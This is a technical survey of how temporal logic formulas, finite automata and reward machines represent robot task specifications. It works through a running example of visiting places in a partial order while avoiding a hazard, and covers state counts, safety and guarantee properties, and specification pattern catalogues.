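# Automata and Temporal Logic as Representations of Learned Task Specifications

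## Traces, temporal logic and finite automata

A task specification is a rule that determines, for every possible course of events, whether it counts as doing the task. Computer scientists have two standard ways of writing such rules, linear temporal logic and finite automata. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, uses formulas about what must happen eventually, always, or before something else. A finite automaton can be drawn as a diagram with a limited number of states and arrows that show how each event moves the machine from one state to another. Both notations are now also used in robotics and machine learning, where a system often has to work out the task from demonstrations or from examples marked as good or bad. The system could store the result as a numerical reward or in the weights of a neural network, but a person can, at least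 in principle, read and correct a formula or an automaton. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of methods for learning temporal logic from examples, give precision and interpretability as the reasons for the interest in temporal logic. They add that writing specifications by hand is tedious and error-prone.

### A task that needs memory

A robot moves through a building with four marked places, a, b, c and h. It must visit a and b in either order, then go to c, and it must never touch h. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) uses the same task in a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, where the agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then a door, and avoid lava throughout. At each step the agent receives an image of the grid, which shows the item it is standing on, if any, but not where it has been. Two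 images of the agent at the door can therefore be identical even though one run has succeeded and the other has skipped the gem.

This makes trouble for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In the usual model, the Markov decision process, the reward at each step depends only on the current state, the action and the state that follows. One might still hope that a clever choice of numbers would do: a little for a, a little for b, a lot for c. No choice works, and the argument is short. Suppose that a, b and c each lie one step from a junction, and that the robot returns to the junction between visits. Compare four runs:

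- a, b, c and b, a, c, which fulfil the task;
- a, a, c and b, b, c, which do not.

Together, the two good runs visit a and b once each at the first step, a and b once each at the second, and c twice at the third. The two bad runs together make the same visits at the same steps, so the two pairs collect the same total reward, whatever reward each visit earns. This is true even with discounting, the common practice of making later rewards count for less. The good runs therefore cannot both score higher than both bad ones.

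The argument adapts one by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), who proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward of this kind. In one example with two states and two actions, the agent must take a different action in each state. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. They also drew random tasks in small random environments, and some of the tasks were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried.

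The robot has the same problem as the reward, because a deterministic policy that looks only at the present location takes the same exit from the junction every time. Both need a small amount of memory to record whether a has happened, whether b has happened, and whether the run is already finished or spoiled. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), which uses similar grid tasks, traces the formal model of such problems, the non-Markovian reward decision process, to Bacchus and colleagues in 1996. Each of the two notations below is a way to supply this memory.

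### From states to traces

A proposition is a statement about the world that is true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at a". P is the finite set of propositions in use, here {a, b, c, h}, and 2^P is the set of all its subsets. A labelling function L from the set of states S to 2^P takes a raw state, which may be a camera image, and returns the set of propositions true in it. Applying L to every state of a run gives a trace, which is a finite, non-empty sequence of sets of propositions. A task specification amounts to the set of traces that fulfil the task.

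Formulas and automata both operate on the trace alone. If the detector behind L wrongly labels a puddle as h, the verdict will be correct for the trace but not for what happened in the building. The problem hardly arises in a simulator, where a programmer can write L in a few lines. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep reinforcement learning with formal languages relies on such hand-written functions. Their own system trains L from labelled runs.

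The running example makes the simplifying assumption that at most one proposition holds per step, which is natural enough for four separate places. Umili and colleagues make the same assumption and add a symbol for an empty cell, which leaves five possible inputs (a, b, c, h and none) instead of the sixteen in the full set 2^P.

### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

Runs of a robot end, so the relevant logic is LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. Its formulas start from propositions and grow by negation (¬), conjunction (∧) and two temporal operators, X for "next" and U for "until". De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define when a formula holds at a given step. For a trace with steps 1 to n, and formulas φ and ψ:

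- A proposition p holds at step i if p belongs to the i-th set of the trace.
- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds at i if both do.
- X φ holds at i if i < n and φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at i if there is a step j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every step from i up to but excluding j.

F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, so φ must hold at some step from i to the end. G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, so φ must hold at every step in that range. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 1.

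Until is stronger than the English word, since φ U ψ is false if ψ never holds. (The paper's formal clause for until is correct, but the informal gloss beside it swaps φ and ψ.) At the last step, X φ is false for every φ, even a tautology, because there is no next step. ¬X ¬φ is therefore weaker than X φ. It is called "weak next", and it is true if φ holds at the next step or there is no next step.

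The original LTL applies the same operators to infinite traces, where every step has a successor and G F a means that a holds infinitely often. On a finite trace, G F a and F G a both mean only that a holds at the last step.

With these operators the task becomes

F a ∧ F b ∧ F c ∧ (¬c U a) ∧ (¬c U b) ∧ G ¬h

The first three parts require the trace to visit each sub-goal. The next two forbid c before the first a and before the first b, and the last forbids h throughout the trace. F a and F b are redundant, because each until already requires its second argument to come true, but including them makes the list of sub-goals explicit.

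Writing the formula also requires a choice that the English sentence left open. Suppose the robot passes through c on its way to a, then visits b, then returns to c. "Visit a and b, then c" could allow this, but the formula above does not, because a run fails permanently if it reaches c before visiting both a and b. The lenient reading can be written as F (a ∧ F c) ∧ F (b ∧ F c) ∧ G ¬h, which only requires some later visit to c after a and some later visit to c after b. This report uses the strict version from here on.

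### The same task as an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has five components: a finite set Σ of input symbols, a finite set Q of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and input. The automaton starts in the initial state and applies δ to the symbols of a trace one after another. It accepts the trace if the state it ends in is accepting. A DFA that accepts exactly the traces that fulfil a task is a task automaton. For the running example six states suffice:

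| State | a | b | c | h | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | got-a | got-b | failed | failed | start |
| got-a | got-a | both | failed | failed | got-a |
| got-b | both | got-b | failed | failed | got-b |
| both | both | both | done | failed | both |
| done (accepting) | done | done | done | failed | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

On the trace none, b, none, a, c, the automaton begins in start, moves through start, got-b, got-b, both and done, and accepts. The trace also satisfies the formula, because a, b and c all occur, c stays false until a holds at step 4 and until b holds at step 2, and h never holds.

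The trace a, none, c, b, c passes through the states got-a, got-a, failed, failed, failed. It violates ¬c U b because c holds at step 3, before the first b at step 4. The later b and c cannot undo this violation, which is why the row for failed leads only back to failed. The trace a, b is also rejected, but only because it stops too early. It ends in the state both, and one more step with c would have completed the task.

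A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) differs from a DFA in that δ may return several next states, or none. An NFA accepts an input sequence if at least one path of allowed transitions from the initial state reads the whole sequence and ends in an accepting state. A DFA can track the set of states the NFA could be in after each input, so every NFA has an equivalent DFA whose states are sets of NFA states. Rabin and Scott introduced this subset construction in 1959. The resulting DFA can be much larger than the NFA.

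A reward machine is a finite automaton that also pays out a reward on its transitions. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a general version that issues a whole reward function in each state, and a simple version that issues a number for each state and input. To turn the table into a reward machine of the simple kind, pay 1 for the step from both to done and 0 for everything else, and end the episode on reaching done or failed. (Ending it at done means that touching h afterwards no longer counts, because there is no afterwards.)

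Definitions vary slightly between papers. *RM-VLM* (2026) attaches the reward to the pair of old and new states and allows optional accepting and rejecting states. Umili and colleagues attach it to the state the machine has reached, so the agent collects the reward again at every step while the machine remains in the done state, unless the episode ends.

The argument about the four runs doesn't apply to a reward machine, because the machine changes what counts as the current state. The reward at c depends on history if the state describes only the building. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that pairing the building state with the machine state removes this dependence, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies again. A policy over these pairs can take a different exit from the junction in got-a than in got-b. A reward that doesn't depend on history is a reward machine with a single state.

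A reward machine can also carry information that a task automaton lacks. For example, adding a reward of 0.1 for the first visit to *a* would not change which traces succeed, but it would change the agent's preferences among the unsuccessful ones.

### When two histories need different states

The smallest DFA for the example has six states. This follows from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. Two histories need different states exactly when adding the same continuation to both can produce one trace that fulfils the task and one that does not. Otherwise, they can share a state. The smallest DFA has one state for each group of histories that can share a state, and if there are infinitely many groups, no DFA exists.

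The histories a, b and b, a fall into one group, because whatever the robot does next, the verdict is the same for both. The order in which it reached a and b is information that the automaton can drop. For the six groups that remain, five continuations are enough to tell them apart:

| History so far | nothing more | c | b, c | a, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | reject | reject | reject | reject | accept |
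| a | reject | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| b | reject | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| a, b | reject | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| a, b, c | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| h | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |

No two rows agree, so no two of these histories can share a state. Each state of the smallest DFA thus records what about the past affects which continuations the DFA accepts. With more sub-goals, the number of states depends on how strictly the task orders the sub-goals. The lenient formula, where an early c is harmless, also needs six states. Its DFA differs from the table only in three entries of the c column, where start, got-a and got-b lead back to themselves.

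### What a DFA can express and a formula cannot

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, but some DFAs have no equivalent LTLf formula. DFAs accept exactly the regular languages, which are the sets of traces that regular expressions can describe. LTLf expresses only some of these, the star-free languages. A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without the star operator, which means "repeat any number of times". *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) credits the equivalence between temporal logic and star-free languages to Kamp (1968) and to McNaughton and Papert (1971).

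The standard example of the gap is "visit a an even number of times". The DFA has two states, even and odd, and each visit to a switches between them. No LTLf formula expresses this property, and traces in which a holds at every step are enough to show why. The steps of such a trace differ only in how many steps remain. A formula with no temporal operators therefore has the same value at every step. Each nested X extends the stretch at the end of the trace where the value can vary by at most one step. An until extends it by no more than that, because once both its arguments are constant far enough from the end, the until is constant at all earlier steps too. So a formula whose temporal operators nest d deep has the same value on all such traces longer than d, whereas the correct value for "even" changes with every added step.

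One can also check the automaton directly, because a regular language is star-free exactly when its smallest DFA is counter-free, meaning that no repeated block of inputs takes it around a cycle of two or more states. The even-odd automaton is not counter-free, because repeating the input a takes it around such a cycle. In the six-state table, every transition leads to a later state or back to the same one, so the task's automaton is counter-free, as it must be because the task has a formula.

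The gap probably matters little for errands like the running example, since people seldom ask for a parity. When parity does come up, the choice of propositions can remove the need to count. Suppose that a means a light switch is pressed, and that the lamp starts off and must end up off. If a is the only proposition, the specification has to count presses modulo two. If we add the proposition "the lamp is on", which already tracks whether the number of presses is odd, the specification only has to check the last step, and LTLf can express that easily.

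De Giacomo and Vardi close the gap with a second logic, LDLf, which allows regular expressions inside the temporal operators. LDLf can express all regular languages, and deciding whether a formula has a satisfying trace stays in the same complexity class as for LTLf. They prefer a logic to using regular expressions or automata directly because these seem too procedural and low-level, and regular expressions have no direct way to write "not" or "and". Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, makes the same distinction between LTL, which declares what should happen, and reward machines, which specify a procedure for rewarding the agent. The difference affects how easily a task can be edited, since lifting the ban on h means deleting G ¬h from the formula but revising an entire column of the table.

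Automata also cannot keep an unbounded count, because they have finitely many states, so no DFA or formula can express "visit a as often as b". Reward machines have the same limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state, which no reward machine can express.

### Translation and synthesis

Two operations take a formula as input, and the literature often mentions them together. One of them, translation, builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. The six-state table is a translation of the running example. Translation uses no information about the building, the robot or its motors, and it doesn't determine how the robot should act. In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi translate the formula into an NFA and then convert the NFA into a DFA, and the size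 can grow enormously in the process.

Synthesis is the problem of finding a strategy for an agent that controls some of the propositions while the environment controls the rest. The strategy sets the agent's propositions at each step, given what the environment has done so far, so that the resulting trace satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. The same paper solves this as a game on the translated DFA. The algorithm starts with the set of accepting states and repeatedly adds every state from which the agent has a choice that leads into the set no matter how the environment responds, until the set stops growing. A strategy exists exactly when the final set contains the initial state, and the search takes time linear in the number of states.

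Suppose that b now stands for a parcel that a colleague may or may not deliver, instead of a place. A delivery may coincide with one of the robot's own moves, and such a step counts as a delivery and as a move. The set begins with the state done. It then gains the state both, from which the robot can go to c, and then the state got-b, from which the robot can go to a. It gains no other states, because the task cannot succeed from start or got-a without the parcel, and the colleague can withhold it forever. The initial state is outside the set, so no strategy guarantees success, although the DFA still accepts infinitely many traces.

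## Encoding goal sequences and safety constraints

Most task specifications combine a few kinds of requirement, each of which needs only a small automaton. The table lists four of these kinds. An automaton stays in its current state on any input not listed in the third column.

| Task | Formula | Moves of the smallest DFA | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b, then c | F(a ∧ XF(b ∧ XF c)) | 0 to 1 on a, 1 to 2 on b, 2 to 3 on c; accepts in 3 | 4 |
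| never h | G ¬h | clear to failed on h; accepts in clear | 2 |
| no c until a | ¬c U a | waiting to free on a, waiting to failed on c without a; accepts in free | 3 |
| serve every request | G(request → F serve) | clear to pending on a request without service, pending to clear on service; accepts in clear | 2 |

An automaton for a sequence of n sub-goals needs n + 1 states, because it only has to record how many sub-goals the robot has reached in order. No two of these states can merge, because the n − k visits that finish the task after the first k sub-goals are too few to finish it from any earlier state.

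XF requires each sub-goal to come at a later step than the one before it. This matters most when a sub-goal repeats. F(a ∧ F a) is true as soon as a holds once, because a single step satisfies both halves, whereas F(a ∧ XF(a ∧ XF a)) requires a at three different steps. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019), a catalogue of formula templates for mobile robots, uses this nesting to set a minimum number of visits and negates it to set a maximum. However, the formula counts steps, so a robot that stays at a for three steps satisfies a minimum of three visits.

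The conditional prohibition ¬c U a also requires the robot to reach a, so a robot that never does violates the formula even if it always avoids c. The weak until, φ W ψ, defined as (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, removes this requirement. The DFA for ¬c W a has the same three states and transitions as the one for ¬c U a, but it also accepts in the waiting state. In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) chose the weak until for a rule that a spacecraft must keep trying to reconnect until its link returns, because the link may never return.

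A response rule needs two states, however many requests arrive, because one service answers all pending requests. The trace "request, request, serve" satisfies the rule, and so does a trace with no requests. A request at the last step violates the rule unless service comes at that same step. This is strict if the recording stopped in the middle of the job. *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (2023) uses a more permissive semantics that accepts such unfinished traces.

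Response rules are also ambiguous about what counts as a request. Suppose someone holds down a call button from step 1 to step 10, and service comes once, at step 5. This trace violates the formula in the table, because the button is still down at step 10 and no service follows. If only the moment of pressing counts as a request, the trace satisfies the rule. Etumi and colleagues wrote their requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into temporal logic. They found that they had to choose between these readings each time, using "upon" for the moment a condition becomes true and "whenever" for every step at which it holds.

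### Formulas that look alike

Menghi and colleagues give the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), which allows the robot to enter the office first if it returns there after the kitchen. If a stands for the kitchen and b for the office, at least four formulas are plausible, and short traces can distinguish them. In one of these traces, a and b are true at the same step. This can't happen with two separate rooms, but it easily can with propositions such as "at the door" and "carrying a parcel".

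| Trace | F a ∧ F b | F(a ∧ F b) | F(a ∧ XF b) | F b ∧ (¬b U a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| b, a | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| a and b together | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| b, a, b | accept | accept | accept | reject |

The formula F a ∧ F b ignores order. F(a ∧ F b) requires b at the same step as some a or later, while F(a ∧ XF b) requires b at a later step, so the two are equivalent if at most one proposition holds per step. Of these formulas and F b ∧ (¬b U a), only the last rejects traces where b occurs before the first a. Menghi and colleagues repair the kitchen formula by adding ¬b U a to F(a ∧ F b), which is equivalent to F b ∧ (¬b U a). Their catalogue also has a stricter template that rejects a, a, b because a repeats before b.

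The automata also differ slightly in size. F(a ∧ F b) and F(a ∧ XF b) need three states each. F a ∧ F b needs a fourth for runs in which only b has occurred, and F b ∧ (¬b U a) needs a fourth for runs that have failed.

Specialists mix up such formulas as well. For a keep-out zone, Etumi and colleagues propose G(moving → ¬zone), which they wrongly call stricter than an older template, G(moving → G ¬zone). They argue that the older formula lets the robot enter the zone at the step when it is moving, but G includes the present step, so the older formula forbids this too. It also bans the zone permanently from the first movement onwards, while the new formula allows the robot to be in the zone whenever it is standing still. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) catalogues such errors.

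### "Always eventually" on a finite trace

On a finite trace, G F p requires only that p hold at the last step. No later steps exist, so F p is true there only if p is, and if p holds there, F p is also true at every earlier step. The formula's DFA has two states, which record whether p held at the latest step.

"Always eventually p" sounds like a demand for regular visits, but on a finite trace it requires only that p hold at the last step. A guard who passes p every minute all night but stops one step short of it fails, while a guard who spends the night elsewhere and reaches p just before the end succeeds. The patrolling template of Menghi and colleagues, written for infinite traces, is G F a ∧ G F b for two places a and b. On a finite trace, it would require the robot to be in both places at the last step, so no run can satisfy it.

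Extending the trace by repeating its final state forever doesn't help, because p then recurs forever exactly when it holds in that state. Bauer and Haslum analyse this common approach in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting "always" and "eventually" directly is pointless on finite traces, but that nesting them through another connective, as in G(request → F serve), is still meaningful. A specification for a patrol that ends can instead require a number of rounds. For two places and r rounds, this gives a sequence of 2r sub-goals, which needs an automaton with 2r + 1 states.

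### Safety and bad prefixes

A robot that touches h has failed permanently, while one that hasn't yet reached a may still succeed. A finite trace is a bad prefix of a specification if it and all its continuations violate the specification. A safety constraint is a specification for which every violating trace begins with a bad prefix. A finite trace is a good prefix if it and all its continuations satisfy the specification. Some authors call a specification a guarantee if every satisfying trace begins with a good prefix. Others call this property co-safety, the term that *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) uses.

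The smallest DFA for a safety constraint has at most one rejecting state, and no transition leads out of it. The same is true of accepting states in the smallest DFA for a guarantee. For example, the safety constraint G ¬h and the guarantee F h have the same two-state diagram with the accepting and rejecting states swapped, because each formula negates the other.

By this test, ¬c U a is a guarantee, although it reads like a prohibition. Its only accepting state is "free", which the automaton never leaves once it enters. A trace that reaches c before a has a bad prefix, but a trace that has reached neither violates the formula and can still be extended to satisfy it. ¬c W a is a safety constraint, so choosing U over W gives the robot a goal as well as a restriction.

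A response rule has neither good nor bad prefixes, because a pending request can always be served later and a new request can always go unserved. The running example combines a goal with a safety constraint. Touching h produces a bad prefix, but no good prefix exists, because the robot can still touch h even after reaching c.

These distinctions matter when judging a run before it ends. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) describes LTL3, a logic that labels a prefix true, false or unknown. In LTL3, a response rule stays unknown forever. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which engineers use to check the events of a running system, divides unknown into "currently true" and "currently false", for a total of four verdicts (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, 2025). In the six-state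 automaton for the running example, "done" corresponds to currently true, "failed" to false, and the other four states to currently false.

*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) reduces guarantees and safety constraints over infinite traces to statements about their finite prefixes. A guarantee holds exactly when some finite prefix satisfies a certain finite-trace formula, and a safety constraint holds exactly when every finite prefix does.

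### Conjunction multiplies states

One can impose two requirements at once by running their automata side by side on the same trace. The combined automaton's states are pairs, with one state from each original automaton. It accepts when both originals accept, so its language is the intersection of their languages. If the originals have m and n states, the combined automaton has at most m × n.

A DFA that combines several rules sometimes needs a separate state for every combination of the rules' individual states. With two response rules, one for deliveries and one for cleaning, the combinations are nothing pending, only a delivery pending, only cleaning pending, and both pending. No two of these states can merge, because some set of services would complete every pending request in one but not in the other. With k such rules the smallest DFA has 2^k states, so ten rules need 1,024 states,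 although the formula is only ten times as long as for one rule.

Prohibitions add far fewer states. Combining the three-goal sequence with "never h" gives 4 × 2 = 8 pairs, but the four pairs in which the robot has touched h merge into one, which leaves five states. Any number of "never" constraints combined need only two states. In the running formula, the three eventualities and the ban on h have two states each, and the two untils have three each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. The smallest DFA has only six states, because many combinations can never occur, such as one where F a is fulfilled while ¬c U a is still pending, and all those with a failed part merge.

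### Catalogues of templates

Professional engineers who write such formulas reuse a small number of templates. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, covering hardware, communication protocols, avionics and other systems. They matched 511 of them (92%) to a template. Three templates, for response rules and for conditions that always or never hold, covered 80% of the sample. Only nine specifications matched templates for longer chains of events, so the goal sequences common in robotics were rare among them.

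The 92% figure is slightly high because it includes 49 instances of two variants of the response rule that were found during the survey. Without them, the share would be 83%. The catalogue may also have influenced what people wrote, since all 139 specifications that the group and its associates produced after introducing it matched a template.

Menghi and colleagues built their robotic catalogue of 22 templates from 245 requirements in the robotics literature, and the 2021 journal version gives the same totals. They report that the catalogue covers 1,154 of 1,251 formal specifications, again 92%. Most of these specifications came from one collection of 1,216, of which only 424 matched at first. The number rose after they added new trigger templates, counted plain statements about the initial state, and rewrote formulas that referred to the past. Because the additions came from the same specifications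 they were then used to cover, the final figure is a weak guide to how well the catalogue would cover new ones.

Etumi and colleagues provide a better test because they applied the existing templates to a field the templates weren't made for. Of 116 requirements for space robots, 41 fitted a template unchanged and 52 needed a variant, often one restricted to a mode of operation such as safe mode. The existing templates therefore covered 35% of the requirements, or 80% if variants count. Most of the rest needed one of five new templates. The five experts they consulted identified further gaps, such as recovery from failures, time limits, and statements about every robot in a swarm. Some of these gaps can't be filled by adding another LTL template. For example, one expert pointed out that a robot might be allowed into a keep-out zone for a short time, which requires a logic that can express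 real time.

Even when a template fits a requirement, the requirement's meaning may remain unclear. In another test, two members of Menghi's team independently translated 436 requirements from plain English. They judged 370 (85%) expressible, but chose the same templates for only 112 of these. They flagged another 102 as ambiguous. For the remaining 156, their translations differed even though neither had seen an ambiguity.

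Templates help a learning system by shrinking the set of formulas it has to consider. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) builds every candidate formula from three templates: conditions that always hold, sub-goals that must eventually happen, and orderings of the form ¬c U a. The running example can be built from these three, but a response rule, the most common template in the 1999 survey, cannot.

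### Tasks beyond finite memory

Suppose instead that each service answers only one request, so after N requests the robot must serve exactly N times. No DFA can do the unbounded counting this requires. If N has a fixed maximum, a DFA exists, but its number of states grows with that maximum.

One solution is to add a stack, a list that the machine can read and change only at the top. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and return by the same path. On the way in, the machine puts each move on top of the stack. On the way back, the agent must make the opposite of the top move, which the machine then removes. Four states are enough for a path of any length.

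Training episodes always have a step limit, so in principle a DFA could handle this task too, but it would need a different state for each path. In open space there are 4^10 (over a million) paths of ten moves.

The stack moves this problem from the machine to the agent, whose policy must now take the stack's contents into account. A policy that uses the whole stack may have to distinguish exponentially many cases, so Varricchione and colleagues also define policies that use only the top k symbols. In the maze, k = 1 is enough because the next move back depends only on the top symbol, which leaves five cases (four directions and an empty stack). Agents limited to the top symbol learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while agents that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest. In general, though, the hidden part of the stack can contain information the agent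 needs. The paper's test for whether a given k is enough requires first solving the full problem with a cap on the size of the stack.

Donnelly and colleagues instead use RML, which lets specifications store values in variables. To require N occurrences of A followed by N occurrences of B, the specification raises a counter at each A and lowers it at each B. After every event, the monitor rewrites the specification to describe what remains to be done, and the agent receives the rewritten specification as part of its state. In their main experiment, the agent read a number N from a cell, visited B and C, and then had to visit D N times. It learned the task for every N they tried, up to 10.

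With that limit, an ordinary reward machine can still represent the task, so the experiment demonstrates RML's convenience more than any extra expressive power. Donnelly and colleagues show that, for a task that branches on whether a count has reached M, a reward machine needs a number of branches proportional to M, while the RML specification stays the same size. Without a limit on N, the monitor can have infinitely many states, and the usual guarantee that tabular reinforcement learning converges no longer applies. It is also unknown exactly which tasks RML can express and which questions about its monitors are decidable.

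## Encoding tasks whose steps are only partly ordered

A goal sequence fixes the order of every pair of sub-goals. The running example fixes the order of only two pairs, a before c and b before c, and the robot can choose the order of a and b. Such a task is described by a strict partial order, which is a relation ≺ on the sub-goals, read "must come before". No sub-goal comes before itself, and if x ≺ y and y ≺ z, then x ≺ z. If neither x ≺ y nor y ≺ x holds for two sub-goals x and y, the robot may do them in either order.

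A completed set is a set of sub-goals that a run can have finished at some moment without breaking the order. Formally, it is a set I such that if y is in I and x ≺ y, then x is also in I. Mathematicians call such sets order ideals or down-sets. The running example has five: the empty set, {a}, {b}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. It excludes {c} and {a, c} because c must come after both a and b. The task automaton has one state for each of these five sets, plus the failed state.

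The formula for a partly ordered task has one part ¬y U x for each pair x ≺ y, and F x for each sub-goal x with nothing after it. It can omit pairs that follow from others. For example, if a must precede b and b must precede c, the formula doesn't need ¬c U a.

### One state per completed set

We assume for now that at most one sub-goal is completed per step and that a completed sub-goal stays completed. The smallest task automaton then has exactly one state for each possible set of completed sub-goals, plus a rejecting state if violating the order fails the task.

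That many states are enough, because the automaton only has to store the current completed set I. When it reads a sub-goal x, it moves to I ∪ {x} if that is a completed set and to the rejecting state if not. It accepts when the set contains every sub-goal.

No two different completed sets can share a state. One of them, say I, must contain a sub-goal x that the other, J, lacks. If a history that has completed I and a history that has completed J are both continued with the same sequence, made up of the sub-goals missing from I in any permitted order, only the first fulfils the task, because the second never includes x. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the two histories therefore need different states. For example, if I = {a} and J = {b}, the continuation b, c completes the task after a but not after b.

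The rejecting state differs from all of these because no continuation of a failed run can satisfy the task. If the task imposes no order, ordering violations cannot occur, and the automaton needs a rejecting state only if there is a safety constraint such as the ban on h.

An NFA needs at least as many states as there are completed sets. Suppose I contains a step x that J lacks. If the NFA could be in the same state after the history for I and after the history for J, each time on an accepting path, then joining the part of J's path before that state to the part of I's path after it would give an accepted run without x. *On the state complexity of closures and interiors of regular languages* (2014) uses this kind of argument, called a fooling-set argument, to show that an NFA needs 2^n states to check that all of n letters have occurred.

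### Ten sub-goals

The number of completed sets depends heavily on the shape of the order. The table shows four orders on ten sub-goals, and its counts of precedence pairs exclude those that follow from others.

| Order | Precedence pairs | Completed sets | Full orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| one chain | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| two independent chains of five | 8 | 36 | 252 |
| nine in any order, then the tenth | 9 | 513 | 362,880 |
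| no order | 0 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |

If ten sub-goals form two independent chains of five, the robot has finished between zero and five sub-goals in each chain at any point, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 possible sets of finished sub-goals. A full ordering interleaves the chains, and there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten positions go to the first chain. If the sub-goals have no required order, any subset can be finished, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 sets and 10! = 3,628,800 orderings.

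The automaton saves space because different orderings pass through the same sets. *Model rejection and parameter reduction via time series* (2017) proves that the paths from the empty set to the full set, adding one element at a time, correspond one to one with the full orderings. In the last row, 1,024 states represent more than three million orderings. The number of states still doubles with each additional unordered sub-goal, so twenty sub-goals require 1,048,576 states.

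The formula barely changes from row to row. In all four cases it has ten parts. The chain needs nine untils and one F, the two chains need eight untils and two Fs, the third order again needs nine untils and one F, and the unordered task needs ten Fs. A reader who sees only the length of the formula therefore cannot tell an automaton of a dozen states from one of a thousand. (Other formulas need automata of doubly exponential size, for a different reason.)

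The number of completed sets depends mainly on the width w, the size of the largest group of sub-goals with no required order among them. There are at least 2^w completed sets, because the robot can have finished any selection from that group, together with whatever must come before it. Oka (2026), in *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than $2^n$*, notes that if the sub-goals are divided into chains of lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, there are at most (ℓ₁ + 1)(ℓ₂ + 1)⋯ completed sets. Dilworth's 1950 theorem guarantees that w chains are enough, so the count is polynomial in the number of sub-goals if the width stays fixed. For example, a task with 100 sub-goals in two independent chains of 50 has only 51 × 51 = 2,601 completed sets, far fewer than the 2^20 for 20 unordered sub-goals.

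### Counting instead of remembering

A task automaton has to store which sub-goals are finished, so it cannot be shrunk by storing only how many are. After two visits, it has to distinguish a robot that went to a and b from one that went to a and d, because the runs that complete the task are different. Oka uses a similar reduction to count orderings. The standard method computes the number of ways to reach every completed set, which takes about 2^n steps in the worst case. Oka's algorithm groups elements that face the same remaining constraints and records only how many in each group are left, which reduces the time to about 1.791^n.

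A counter does work if the environment itself shows which steps are done. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid where an agent collects boxes, which disappear once collected, and takes them to a station. Its "numeric" reward machine reads a variable that counts the uncollected boxes, so its diagram stays the same size for any number of boxes. The machine has to be expanded before the agent can learn from it, because one machine state covers several stages of the task, and the agent keeps overwriting what it learned at one stage with what it learns at another.

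Merging orderings let Levina and colleagues run larger tasks. Their first machines could contain separate states for different orders of the same boxes, and these exceeded the available memory with more than five boxes. They then labelled each state with its remaining subtasks, its distance from the start and the current objective, and merged states with equal labels. When the subtasks are unordered, this merges states with the same set of completed subtasks, since the remaining subtasks determine the completed ones. With the merged machines, they could run tasks with eight boxes.

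Regular expressions encode such tasks less compactly than automata. *Regular expression length via arithmetic formula complexity* (2020) considers the task of visiting each of n places exactly once, for which an automaton needs no more than 2^n states if it may leave forbidden moves undefined. The shortest regular expression has length 4^n, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any exponential. An expression has no states for different orderings to share, so it must repeat their common parts.

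### Exact sizes for infinite traces

Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński, in *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas*, prove matching results for infinite traces. A Büchi automaton is a nondeterministic automaton that accepts an infinite trace if some path through it visits accepting states infinitely often. They determine the smallest number of states for three families of formulas:

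| Formula | Meaning | Smallest Büchi automaton |
|---|---|---|
| G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₙ | every pᵢ happens infinitely often | n + 1 |
| F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ | every pᵢ happens at least once | 2^n |
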